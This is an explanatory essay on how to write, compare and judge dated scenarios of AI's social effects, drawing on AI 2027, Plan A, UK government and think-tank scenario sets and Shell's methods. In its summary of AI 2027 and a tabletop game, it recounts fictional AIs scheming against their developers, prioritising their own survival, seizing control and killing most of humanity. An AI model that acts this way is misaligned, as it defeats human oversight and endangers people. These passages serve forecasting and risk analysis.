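# Year-by-year scenarios of AI's effects on society: how to write, compare and judge them

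## What a year-by-year AI scenario is and what it is for

A year-by-year AI scenario describes the future of artificial intelligence and society as a story with dated events. The best-known example is Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025), which begins in mid-2025 and ends around 2030. The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo founded to forecast where AI is going, published it. People well outside the field have read it, including Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

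Most entries are about AI companies and governments, but some are about everyone else. In the entry for late 2026, titled "AI Takes Some Jobs", the AI Futures Project describes a year in which the stock market has gone up 30% and AI has begun to replace workers but has also created some new jobs. The market for junior software engineers is in turmoil because AI systems can do everything a computer science degree teaches, while people who know how to manage teams of AIs and check their output earn a lot. Many people fear that the next wave of AI will take their own jobs, and 10,000 of them protest in Washington.

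This passage mixes several kinds of claim. Anyone can check the 30% and the 10,000 against the record. "Turmoil" is harder to check because the answer depends on the measure. Fortune (2026) reported that employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by only 0.2% in the year to April 2026, but that among workers aged 22 to 25 it was shrinking by 3.8% a year. SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, put unemployment among new graduates at 5.6% in early 2026 and thought AI might be part of the reason. The passage also claims that AI's capabilities cause the turmoil. If 4,000 people protested instead of 10,000, the error would matter little to the rest of the scenario. It would matter more if AI did not affect young programmers' prospects, because the public anger that drives later entries comes partly from lost jobs.

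Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that they had chosen precise events and numbers over vague claims, and accepted that the resulting scenario, including its late-2026 entry, would show only "one of many possible futures".

### Stories, forecasts and probabilities

A *scenario* describes one way the future could go, with causes and consequences. Its *storyline* is its single sequence of dated events. Some scenarios, such as *AI 2027*, have a *branch point*, where the story splits into two or more continuations. A *forecast* is a statement of what will happen, or how probable it is, that people can later check. "The stock market will rise by at least 30% in 2026" is a forecast, and so is "there is a 15% chance that the stock market will rise by at least 30% in 2026". A scenario usually contains many statements without probabilities and few with them, which is one reason readers find it hard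 to tell how confident the writer was.

A *distribution* states that confidence in full. It spreads probability over all the possible outcomes or dates, so that the total comes to 100%. Suppose someone asks in which year the number of junior programmers at work in the United States will first fall to half its 2022 level, and a forecaster gives this (invented) answer:

| Year in which it happens | Probability | Running total |
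|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
| 2029 | 15% | 45% |
| 2030 | 12% | 57% |
| 2031 | 8% | 65% |
| 2032 | 5% | 70% |
| 2033 to 2040 | 15% | 85% |
| After 2040, or never | 15% | 100% |

The *modal year*, the year in which the event is most likely to happen, is 2028. The *median date*, by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, falls in 2030, when the running total passes 50%. The median is later because the event can hardly come much earlier than 2027 but could come decades later or not at all. A writer who needs one date for a storyline can reasonably choose 2028, even though the same forecaster gives a 70% chance that the event will come after 2028 or never.

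*AI 2027* has this shape. Its central event is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can match people at nearly all mental work. When the scenario came out, 2027 was the year its authors thought most likely for AGI. Their medians ranged from 2028 to 2035, according to a footnote by the AI Futures Project, so all of them will still lie ahead if 2027 ends without AGI. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the team's material as a readable story, explained the choice of date in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's own median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the work, but the team kept 2027 because he still thought it the most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", one in which things move faster than in about four fifths of the futures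 the team had in mind. Many readers took the title as a prediction that AGI would come in 2027, and in November 2025 the authors added a note to the foreword to correct them.

### Prediction, exploration and recommendation

People write scenarios to predict what will happen, to explore several possible outcomes, or to recommend what should happen. All three kinds can look alike, with dates, invented officials and precise figures, so readers easily judge one kind by the standard for another. Professional scenario planners have made a similar distinction for decades. Crawford, in *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology*, sorts the main approaches by whether they rest on probability, plausibility or preference.

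*AI 2027* is meant as a prediction. "Our goal is predictive accuracy," Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote, and they said they were so specific partly so that people could work out years later who had been right. The test of such a scenario is therefore whether its events happen at about the time stated, and whether its authors were as confident as they had grounds to be. They were more confident about the early years. The AI Futures Project based the entries for 2025 and 2026 largely on extending existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 on, AI speeds up AI research in the scenario, and the authors thought progress could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than they depicted. A fair judge will therefore hold the entry on jobs in 2026 to a stricter standard than anything in 2029.

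Governments and companies mostly use scenarios to explore possible futures. Crawford adopts a definition by the researchers Spaniol and Rowland, in which scenarios come in sets of meaningful alternatives. Each scenario must be judged plausible, meaning that it could happen given what is known, regardless of how likely it is. Pierre Wack, who developed the method at the oil company Shell, wanted managers to "question their own model of reality and change it when necessary". Some AI scenarios follow this tradition. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, built its set of advanced-AI scenarios in steps and used structured feedback sessions with independent experts to refine the drafts.

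An exploratory scenario can succeed without coming true. An education ministry might write three scenarios for the 2030s: AI tutors spread to every classroom, parents force AI out of schools, or entry-level office jobs disappear before anyone has changed the curriculum. At most one of these will resemble what happens. The exercise is still useful if it shows that the ten-year tutoring software contract the ministry was about to sign makes sense in only one of the three. It fails if all three scenarios share an assumption that turns out to be false, such as that most teenagers will still want a university degree.

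*AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, is a clear example of the third purpose. The AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, published it in July 2026 as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In this year-by-year scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development under mutual inspection, so that superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Alexander explains the ground rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). America is assumed to make only good choices, but every other country has to behave believably and tries to thwart America when it has a reason to. Much of the scenario is about social effects. AIs at the level of top human experts become able to do most white-collar jobs, and voters respond with a "citizen's dividend" that starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in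 2035, adjusted for steeply falling prices.

The authors do not expect this to happen. According to Timewell, a Japanese website that summarised the scenario, they put the chance of Plan A at 3 to 15% and the chance of a full-speed race, their Plan D, at 25 to 50%. Those odds would be a serious objection to a prediction, but not to a recommendation, provided the plan could work if the people in charge chose it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes Kokotajlo's view that it is still good to recommend what would actually be good, even to an audience that will probably not listen.

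A recommendation can be faulted because its outcome would be bad, because some step in it could not be carried out, or because another plan would do better. Alexander reports that Kokotajlo wanted Plan A to serve as a minimum standard, so that when a politician proposes a ban on data centres or a job retraining programme, voters can ask where that policy would eventually lead and whether the result would be as good as the one Plan A describes. One reader soon argued, in a comment under the AI Futures Project's announcement, that the plan leaves out an option with strong political appeal, a US government takeover of the AI companies. The reader also doubted that a deal with China could coexist with private ownership of those companies. This is an objection to the plan's feasibility, and it would stand even if every date in the story were sensible.

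### From Kahn and Shell to *AI 2027*

Scenario writing is much older than worries about AI. Crawford credits its development in the West largely to Herman Kahn, who worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, from 1948 to 1961, and then to Wack, who was at Shell from 1971 to 1982. Their successors work mainly for organisations such as companies and ministries. They write several stories about forces outside the organisation, and its managers test their plans against each one.

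In August 2021, Kokotajlo wrote the blog post *What 2026 looks like* (2021) for an event called Vignettes Workshop. It set out a single "detailed future history". He wrote an account of 2022, took it as given, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued this way to 2026. He aimed for a story good enough that he knew of no equally detailed one that seemed clearly more plausible to him. The post appeared more than a year before ChatGPT and later became known for its accuracy, despite some misses. OpenAI hired him in 2022, and he left in 2024. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's first large scenario, was the sequel that the post had promised. By then others had tried the form too; Astral Codex Ten names the writers L Rudolf L and Josh C as predecessors. For *AI 2027*, the team kept the method of repeatedly asking what would happen next, and added about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more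 than 100 people.

The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain trains AI systems to do AI research, and by early 2026 they make its progress in algorithms 50% faster. China pools its own AI research, and in February 2027 its spies steal OpenBrain's latest model, Agent-2. Agent-3, which follows in March, is better than any human programmer. The public gets a cheap version in July, companies almost stop hiring programmers, and one American in ten, mostly young, considers an AI a close friend. By September Agent-4 surpasses every human at AI research, and OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that it is working against the company. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo in October, the public is furious, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The AI Futures Project wrote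 two endings from this point. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's own goals, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and over the next two years officials hand more and more of the economy and the armed forces to AI. The American and Chinese systems then arrange a sham peace treaty that merges them into one, and in mid-2030 the merged AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 against continuing. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, returns to models whose reasoning people can read, takes over most of its American rivals' computing power and reaches superintelligence in April 2028 with AIs that follow human instructions. The United States and China agree on a treaty in July, the Vice President wins the November election, and 2029 brings a basic income, cures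 for many diseases and soaring wealth inequality. Around 2030 a bloodless coup planned by the AIs ends Communist rule in China. The AI Futures Project leaves open whether the small committee that controls the American AIs ever gives up its power.

The two endings are given equal prominence, but they are not meant to be equally likely. The authors wrote the race ending as what seemed most plausible to them. The slowdown ending is a conditional prediction, describing what they thought was the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same branch point. They warned that it rested on optimistic technical assumptions and that they did not recommend it.

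The two endings differ on whether humanity survives, but hardly at all on employment. Both cover the mass job loss of 2028 in nearly the same sentence, in which AI systems in government manage the transition so skilfully that people are happy to lose their jobs. This is a brief and very hopeful guess about the part of the future that most readers would feel first, whereas the AI research of 2027 gets a month-by-month account. A scenario can have many dates and still have little detail on how a society changes over decades. This raises the question of whether several stories, or a set of probabilities, would show more about AI's long-run social effects than a single dated story. People will go on writing dated stories in any case, so readers also need a way to tell a good one from a bad one.

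## Choosing between one story, several stories and a set of probabilities

The best form for describing AI's effects on society depends on the question. In a city where insurance companies are the main employers, for example, a single storyline can show how AI could empty the offices, and a story with branch points can show what difference a council decision would make. A set of contrasting scenarios can help people check whether the city's building plans would still make sense if things went differently. A probability distribution, with no story, can give the chance that half the claims handlers will have lost their jobs by 2032.

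### What each form costs and hides

A single storyline is good for working out how one event leads to another. A writer might say, for example, that insurers stop hiring trainees in 2027, the largest of them gives up two floors of its building in 2028, and by 2029 the cafés nearby are closing and the local college has dropped its insurance course. The writer has to settle every step, which is slow. Kokotajlo and colleagues scrapped their first complete draft of *AI 2027* and started again. *AI 2040* took up most of the AI Futures Project's time for a year. Readers still see only one possible future, even if the writer thought several others almost as likely.

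A branch point shows what one decision or event could change. The council might vote in 2028 on whether to pay for retraining, and the writer could follow both results to 2035. This takes less work than writing two separate scenarios because the branches share a beginning. Several of the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios use the same opening text until some event sets them apart. But the shared beginning also limits what the branches can cover. *AI 2027* splits only after AI has overtaken human researchers, so it has no ending for readers who expect slower progress.

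People who want to test an existing plan under different conditions need a set of contrasting scenarios. Producing a set takes many people and a lot of coordination. More than 70 experts contributed to the 2023 scenarios that preceded the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). The Centre for Future Generations spent eight months on its set and consulted a group of 20. Each scenario in a set also gets less detail. Wack (1985) recalled in *Scenarios* that writing four scenarios as detailed as one of Shell's ordinary plans would have almost quadrupled his team's work. Unless the writers give likelihoods, readers may take an outlandish scenario as seriously as a probable one.

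A probability distribution suits questions of when, how many and how likely, and forecasters can revise it quickly. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The forecasters put new data and estimates into an existing model, whereas a storyteller would have had to redate nearly every later event. The new median doesn't cover what happens to the engineers or to the universities that train them, and it may be wrong. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, points out that AI experts disagree widely and that their answers change with the wording of the question. The group recommends scenarios as a complement to forecasts,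 partly because scenarios show which questions are worth forecasting.

### Crossing two uncertainties

Many planners build a set of scenarios with the two-axis method. They list the forces that could shape the future and choose two that matter a great deal and are hard to predict. They give each force two extremes and combine them to make four scenarios. For the insurance city, one axis could be whether AI can handle a whole claim by itself, and the other whether regulators allow it to. If AI can do this and regulators allow it, the offices empty. If AI can do it but regulators forbid it, thousands of people keep their jobs approving AI's decisions. If AI can't do it but regulators allow it anyway, insurers may cut staff too early and leave customers with bad decisions. If AI can't do it and regulators forbid it, little changes.

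Wack tried this in France around 1970. His team combined the supply of natural gas (large or small) with the French rules on oil (unchanged or liberalised), but the four resulting scenarios did not help anyone make decisions. The team had crossed two uncertainties that every manager already knew about, and got "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting strategic solutions". But studying the uncertainties closely taught them to look for what Wack called predetermined elements, events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, and whose consequences are still to come. Heavy rain on the upper Ganges, for example, will cause a flood downstream within days. The children who will be 15 in 2040 are already alive, so a study of AI in schools should have the same number of pupils in every scenario. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013) write in *Living in the Futures* that such grids were "never core"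 to Shell's practice. People associate them with Shell because Peter Schwartz, who ran its scenario team in the early 1980s, later promoted them at a consultancy.

Two axes are often too few, but the number of combinations grows very fast with each added factor. Convergence Analysis cites a study of EU competition law by Hua and Belfield, whose factors allowed 486 combinations. Hua and Belfield gave up on combining most of the factors and examined them one by one, so they could miss effects that appear only when two factors occur together. Kilian and colleagues had 14 factors and 15,116,544 combinations. They asked experts for forecasts on each factor and used a computer to find four scenarios that captured the main clusters of answers. This approach, called morphological analysis, relies on many combinations making no sense. The UK government and the Centre for Future Generations both used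 versions of it.

### The UK government's five scenarios

In 2023 the Government Office for Science chose five "critical uncertainties", factors that would matter greatly for AI's future and that nobody could predict well: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. The office described two plausible extremes in 2030 for each one, which gave 32 combinations. The team compared each outcome with every other and threw out the combinations that were implausible or contradictory. Thirteen remained, and experts voted for the five that seemed most varied and informative.

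For the 2026 edition, the office separated job losses from adoption and made them a sixth uncertainty, because how widely people use AI differs from how it affects employment. The office also scored each uncertainty from 1 to 5, rewrote all the narratives and added Augmented Growth to balance the risks with more of the benefits.

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | What happens to jobs |
|---|---|---|
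| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Losses mostly in certain sectors and junior roles |
| Open Frontier | The same | Considerable losses |
| Augmented Growth | Can do most tasks of a remote worker | Some losses, but many new roles |
| Transformation Economy | The same | Many office workers lose their jobs |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Widespread losses |

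The pairs are the most instructive part of the set because they show that knowing how capable AI will be in 2030 isn't enough to predict how many people will be out of work. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability, yet jobs fare worse in Open Frontier, where many companies compete and people can cheaply run capable AI models themselves. AI is also about equally capable in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. Law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks in Augmented Growth, whereas employers in Transformation Economy have strong reasons to replace them.

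The office left out any action by the UK government so that departments could add their own policies and see what changed. The scenarios are therefore useful for testing policies, but they are a poor guide to what the government would do, especially in later years. In Transformation Economy, a large share of office workers lose their jobs within a few years, and no government would let that happen without responding.

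The office also gave no likelihoods, and it warned that the scenarios are not mutually exclusive. The real future will have elements of each and could move from one to another. So a department should not spend time arguing about which of the five is right. It could plan for Slow Burn in the courts and Transformation Economy in banking at the same time.

Some of the other gaps, which the office itself lists, matter more for AI's long-run social effects. The office generally assumed that more capable AI would be more widely used. So there is no scenario in which AI could do most office work but hospitals, courts and schools hardly use it, although law or distrust could easily lead to that. The scenarios also have no axis for loneliness, inequality, education or job quality. These appear in the narratives as consequences, if at all, and the office suggests that policymakers develop them further.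 A school system that used the five scenarios as they stand would find a lot about the labour market its pupils will enter but little about how they will learn.

### The Centre for Future Generations' ten endings

*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, has five scenarios, each with two endings, and summarises them for readers on a grid with two variables. Progress is either fast, because AI automates AI research, or gradual. Control of advanced AI is either centralised in one dominant actor or spread among competitors. The scenarios don't come from the two-axis method, which would have given four.

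The Centre started with 25 factors that could change important decisions. It kept nine that were as independent as possible and turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold or whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, sign a binding safety agreement. The nine questions have 512 possible sets of answers. To narrow these down, the team looked at pairs and triplets of answers and removed those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it dropped a US–China AI race without automated AI research because it thought governments would not race so hard for anything less. It then grouped what remained into about ten narratives, drafted them year by year and sent them to experts. Some doubted that an arms race had to end in open conflict, so the Centre gave that scenario a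 second ending with a long, tense stand-off.

Two of these choices bias the set. The Centre left out futures in which powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. The proportion of good and bad endings is therefore a poor guide to how likely each is. The Centre also removed factors including job loss (AI raising US unemployment by at least five percentage points) and rapid uptake (more than a billion people using AI every week). It considered both "downstream", meaning that they follow largely from other factors such as what AI can do. But job losses differ greatly between the UK scenarios at the same level of capability, which suggests otherwise. The Centre's stories do mention jobs, but it did not use different employment outcomes to create separate scenarios.

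In *Plateau*, the gradual and decentralised scenario, AI companies run short of good training data, progress flattens by late 2026, and small models adapted to local languages spread to phones and laptops. In 2027 the leading company stakes everything on one enormous training run. If the run disappoints, AI shares crash, but people have time to adapt, doctors learn to check AI diagnoses, and by 2029 AI is an ordinary tool. If the run succeeds, a rival soon releases a similar model that anyone can download, hackers remove its safeguards, and ransomware hits shops and town councils. Young people adjust, while many older people feel increasingly shut out.

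The branch point is useful here because it shows that a technical success could be worse for a town council than a failure. However, the shared beginning has matched events poorly. Progress in *Plateau* has flattened by November 2026, but that month *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cited an estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Anyone using the set today should give *Plateau* less attention than the Centre did in April 2025, though the set has no weights to adjust.

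### The case for a single storyline

Someone who tells one story has to commit to details that other people can check. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on the scenario's numerical measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. It would be hard to grade a set of stories that runs from a slowdown to a take-off, because almost any outcome will resemble one of them. Forecasters can also grade a set of probabilities, but only on the few questions it covers.

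Specific details also give critics something to correct. Wei Dai, a reader, asked why Agent-4 would not realise that OpenBrain's safety team had caught it, and fight back. Kokotajlo called this a good objection and gave several reasons why the story could still hold, in an exchange that he and his colleagues published. Another reader, Yitzi, wrote a rival scenario in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay the decisive acceleration until the next decade. A table of probabilities would hardly have provoked either response. But the team also noticed that most of the bets people offered them depended on whether AI would start rapidly improving itself in 2027 or 2028, which suggests that a story may contain far fewer independent claims than dated details.

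Stories also attract readers. Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in its first few weeks. The AI Futures Project aimed its later probability model at a narrower audience. A plot gives people a reason to read to the end, although visitor numbers don't measure how many did.

The economist Robin Hanson took the single scenario much further in his book *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes a society where computer copies of human brains, or "ems", do almost all the work. The economist Bryan Caplan, in a reply also titled *The Age of Em*, quotes Hanson as wanting to show "just how much I can say about this scenario". Hanson argued that basic theory can tell us a lot about distant societies. His evidence included Xanadu, a hypertext project he worked on from 1984 to 1993, whose members foresaw many features of the Web. Scott Alexander, who quotes this passage in *Book Review*,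 thought Hanson was overstating his case, because nearly all the successful forecasters he cited had looked only 10 to 30 years ahead and most of their predictions were simple numbers such as population.

Caplan objected that Hanson had left out what most people would want to know. The book has little about biological humans, because Hanson thought very little would happen to them in this period. Caplan replied that they would become fabulously rich people of leisure almost overnight, and wanted to know how happy they would be, how many children they would have and how they would compete for status. *AI 2027* has the same fault when it covers the mass job loss of 2028 in one sentence. Hanson maintained that most of his predictions would hold even if Caplan's main criticisms were right, so in *Hanson's Predictions* Caplan examined five pages chosen by a random number generator. Anyone can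 test a long scenario this way, by picking pages at random and asking how much of each would still be true if a central premise failed.

According to AI Impacts, a research group, Hanson thinks futurists should spread out over different scenarios roughly in proportion to how likely each one is, with some extra weight for those with extreme consequences. This is a good defence of writing a single storyline, because one author can explore one scenario in depth while others cover the rest. This defence fails when one story becomes so famous that hardly anyone reads the others.

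### The case against, and the replies

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that *AI 2027* described no other scenarios and did not estimate how likely any others were. He conceded in a footnote that it has two endings and that his comments are about the darker one. An appendix, which Marcus thought thoughtful, gave a spread of dates, and its forecasters allowed that superhuman coding might arrive much later, possibly after 2050. Marcus objected that the story left out this doubt. His complaint is fair, because people who read only the story most need to be told how unsure its authors are.

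Marcus also thought that the dates were too early by years, if not decades, but events have contradicted him. Lifland and colleagues calculated that by November 2026 AI was speeding up AI research as much as it does in the story in April 2027. Even a story with accurate dates, though, can leave its readers unprepared for any other course of events.

*Thoughts on AI 2027*, by Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth". History is full of wars, tariffs and scandals, and Harms thinks such shocks can slow AI down more than they can speed it up. Kokotajlo and colleagues largely agree. They suppose that a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30% chance. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. But a writer who always chooses the most likely next event will leave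 out all three, because each is unlikely by itself.

*Why did you pick this setup?*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that even the exact true course of events might make a poor scenario, because it would contain so many strange accidents that readers would lose sight of the general dynamics and find the story less believable. This is a good reason to leave out shocks when the aim is to explain a mechanism, such as how automation could weaken trade unions, but not when the aim is to predict, as it is in *AI 2027*.

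Shell's planners always wrote several scenarios, but the number changed. According to Wilkinson and Kupers, they began with six or seven. By the mid-1970s three were common, but managers kept picking the middle one as a best guess, and from 1989 the norm was two. *A perceptive and persistent pioneer*, a profile of Wack, points out that when one of two scenarios is optimistic and the other pessimistic, managers tend to settle on something halfway between them. Wack advised never using more than four. The UK government's five scenarios and the Centre's ten endings both exceed that limit, which may be acceptable in a reference work but is too many for a meeting.

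Wack's team presented six scenarios at Shell in 1972, but no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres acted on what they had learned. By 1973 the team had concluded that oil prices would rise sharply whatever else happened, so it put the rise into all its main scenarios and discarded the ones that avoided it. The only exceptions were two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, kept to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too soon. The oil crisis began that autumn. Someone who is nearly sure that AI will be able to do most office work by 2035 could likewise include that in every main scenario and vary what employers, schools and voters do about it.

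### Which form to use

| Purpose | Time horizon | Audience | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the gaps in one's own expectations and invite correction | One to five years | Researchers, journalists, general readers | One storyline, with median dates stated beside it |
| Show what a particular decision would change | A few years on either side of the decision | The people deciding, and voters | A story that branches at that decision |
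| Test a plan that has to work in different conditions | Five to twenty years | Ministries, school systems, companies | Two to four contrasting scenarios |
| Set a budget, a reserve or a deadline | Any, if the event has a clear definition | Analysts and budget holders | A distribution |
| Explore what one premise would mean for a whole society | Decades | Specialists and patient readers | One detailed scenario, read alongside others |

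These time horizons are approximate. A single storyline suits the near future because each step depends on the ones before it, so errors build up. The Government Office for Science wrote full narratives only for 2030 and added a few paragraphs on 2040, when outcomes become much more uncertain. Contrasting scenarios stay useful over longer periods because they do not depend on a single sequence of events, provided that their axes are about things that will still matter. For AI's effects over twenty years, ownership of the companies that replaced the workers is probably a better axis than the quality of the best model in 2028.

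The audience should influence the choice of axes as well as the form. Shell's top managers largely ignored its scenarios in the 1980s, and one explanation is that the scenario team had not listened to what worried them. Joseph Jaworski, who later led the team, spent six months interviewing executives, with more than 100 interviews of three or four hours each, according to Wilkinson and Kupers. A city council could do the same with a dozen interviews.

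The forms also work well together. The insurance city could start with one storyline, written in a week, to find out what it is assuming. If the story depends on whether regulators let AI settle claims, the city can write two or three scenarios that differ on that point, and the council can test its plan for a new office district against each. It can then ask forecasters how likely regulators are to give permission in each year, because the builders need to know whether to start now or wait.

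## Writing the timeline

A council with a week and a research team with a year can use the same method to write a storyline. They describe the first period, ask what would happen next, use the answer to write the second period, and continue this way to the end. Then they discard the draft and start again.

The first period of *AI 2027* ran only to mid-2025, a few months after publication. Kokotajlo and colleagues had no particular ending in mind, and they repeated the whole cycle many times before they had a scenario they thought plausible. Starting again helps because writing the later years usually changes a writer's view of the earlier ones. Suppose a writer working on the insurance city's story reaches 2031 and finds that the council can't pay for retraining, because empty offices stopped bringing in property tax in 2029. The city treasurer would have seen this coming in 2028. If the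 writer changes only the 2031 entry, the story will imply that the treasurer missed the problem for three years.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, co-author Lifland said he wrote the first version in early 2024, more than a year before publication, with a little help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined in mid-2024. Romeo Dean worked part-time on the forecasts of computing power and security, and Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. It helps to have someone else do the rewriting, because authors are slow to cut scenes they are proud of.

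The entries in *AI 2027* cover shorter periods as events speed up. There are five for 2025 and 2026 together, then one a month for much of 2027. A scenario about schools could have just one entry per school year, since budgets, exams and teachers' contracts mostly follow that calendar.

Writers also have to invent details they aren't confident about. In the late-2026 entry, the Pentagon hires OpenBrain through a specific kind of contract. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in a note that they were "not at all confident" this was the most likely arrangement and had picked it to be concrete. Notes like this are worth copying because they stop readers from arguing about details that don't matter.

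### Playing the story out

People who write scenarios alone tend to give every character the writer's opinions. A tabletop exercise can reduce this problem by having a different person speak for each government or company. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes a four-hour exercise for 8 to 14 people. The team has run it more than 30 times, with players including AI researchers, congressional staff and journalists. It starts in April of the scenario's 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman programmer and China has stolen it. The team chose this starting point because they thought it was the last moment in the story that came close to a robust prediction. After that, governments would consider extreme moves.

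Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, played the AI in one of these games, which he describes in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. About a dozen people took part, including one playing the US president, one playing a chief of staff and one man who represented everyone working on AI safety. Each half-hour round covered a few months. Adler rolled dice to determine the AI's values, and got an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. Dice are a good way to settle a question that nobody can answer, because authors who choose the answer themselves may pick the same one every time.

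The AI's abilities grow at the pace of *AI 2027*, so the game tests the story's politics but not its dates. Adler pointed out that it also can't show what a superintelligence would do, since a human has to make its plans. According to the AI Futures Project, every game has had cyberattacks, some have had an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have ended in a world war. An event that happens in nearly every game is a stronger candidate for the storyline than one that happened once. But players from the same social circles may produce the same event because they share beliefs.

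A game can also examine a single moment. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a RAND exercise in which players face one AI crisis. A simulated National Security Advisor leads the discussion, and the players recommend a course of action for the president. This format would work well for one difficult entry in a story about schools. A head teacher, a union official, a parent, someone from the finance ministry and a seller of tutoring software could spend an afternoon arguing over the 2029 budget.

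Authors may be tempted to overrule a war game when they dislike the result. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, about the war games that Japanese commanders held before the Battle of Midway in 1942. In one game, the player commanding the American fleet waited to the north and wrecked the Japanese force. The commanders dismissed the result because they assumed the Americans did not know they were coming. The Americans did know, and the real battle went much the same way. Authors who overrule a game should at least write down the assumption behind that decision.

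### Numbers, supplements and reviewers

*AI 2027* has a small chart beside each chapter with figures for the state of the world at that point. Other figures are in the notes, sometimes with the arithmetic. In January 2027, for example, OpenBrain pays people billions of dollars to record themselves doing long tasks. In a note, *AI 2027* multiplies 20,000 full-time workers by $100 an hour and 2,000 hours a year to get $4 billion. A reader who thinks the work would pay $30 an hour can redo the calculation and get $1.2 billion.

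A story about society works best if it tracks four or five quantities that a statistics office already publishes, such as the number of teachers, the employment rate of recent graduates and the city's income from property tax. Giving every figure for every year keeps the writer from leaving teachers out of 2030 because the plot has moved to Washington.

The longer reasoning behind *AI 2027* is in separate supplements, and Lifland told AXRP that these played different roles. The team forecast computing power early and copied the results into the story. They didn't know what an advanced AI would want, so they listed several hypotheses and used the one they thought most likely. In that hypothesis, the AI comes to value things that help with almost any goal, such as power, for their own sake. Lifland remembered giving it a probability of only about 10 or 20%. The forecasts of when AI would automate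 programming, and how fast it would improve afterwards, came later. They affected the spacing of some milestones but mostly explained reasoning that was already in the story. Scenario writers should tell readers what role each forecast played, because readers may otherwise assume that a model produced the dates.

Hundreds of people reviewed the text before publication, including Gary Marcus, who later publicly criticised it. The company FutureSearch made independent forecasts. The AI Futures Project also offered $100 for each error readers found, at least $250 for changing the authors' minds about an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality rival scenario. A city usually can't pay for rival scenarios, but it can show its draft to an insurer, a union official and an estate agent, who will each spot different mistakes.

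### "Is the world in equilibrium?"

In October 2025, the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposed that people who recommend a policy test it by trying to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. If they can't, something is probably wrong with the policy, but succeeding shows only that it meets a minimum standard.

After each period, the writer checks whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing and the limits it faces. Game theorists call a similar situation a Nash equilibrium. Suppose that in the 2028 entry accountancy firms have stopped hiring graduates, but universities enrol as many accounting students as before. Those students could do better by studying something else. Either applications fall in 2029, or the writer has to explain why they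 don't, perhaps because school careers advisers are using old figures. The AI Futures Project accepts that people sometimes act against their interests out of ignorance or because they can't coordinate, but it wants the writer to state the reason.

Asking what happens next exposes six kinds of fault:

| Fault | Example | Question that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Applause light (an appeal to values that nobody opposes) | Democratic, multinational development of AGI | Who decides what, and how? |
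| Bad analogy | Retraining workers, as in earlier waves of automation | Can AI do the new jobs too? |
| Unexamined consequences | Beating China to AGI | What does America do with its lead before China catches up? |
| Optimistic assumptions | An international safety agreement | Which country would gain by breaking it? |
| Inconsistency | A pause that nobody can check | Which tools does it need, and do they exist yet? |
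| Missing the main problem | Making AI companies liable for harm | Does it affect the most dangerous decision in the story? |

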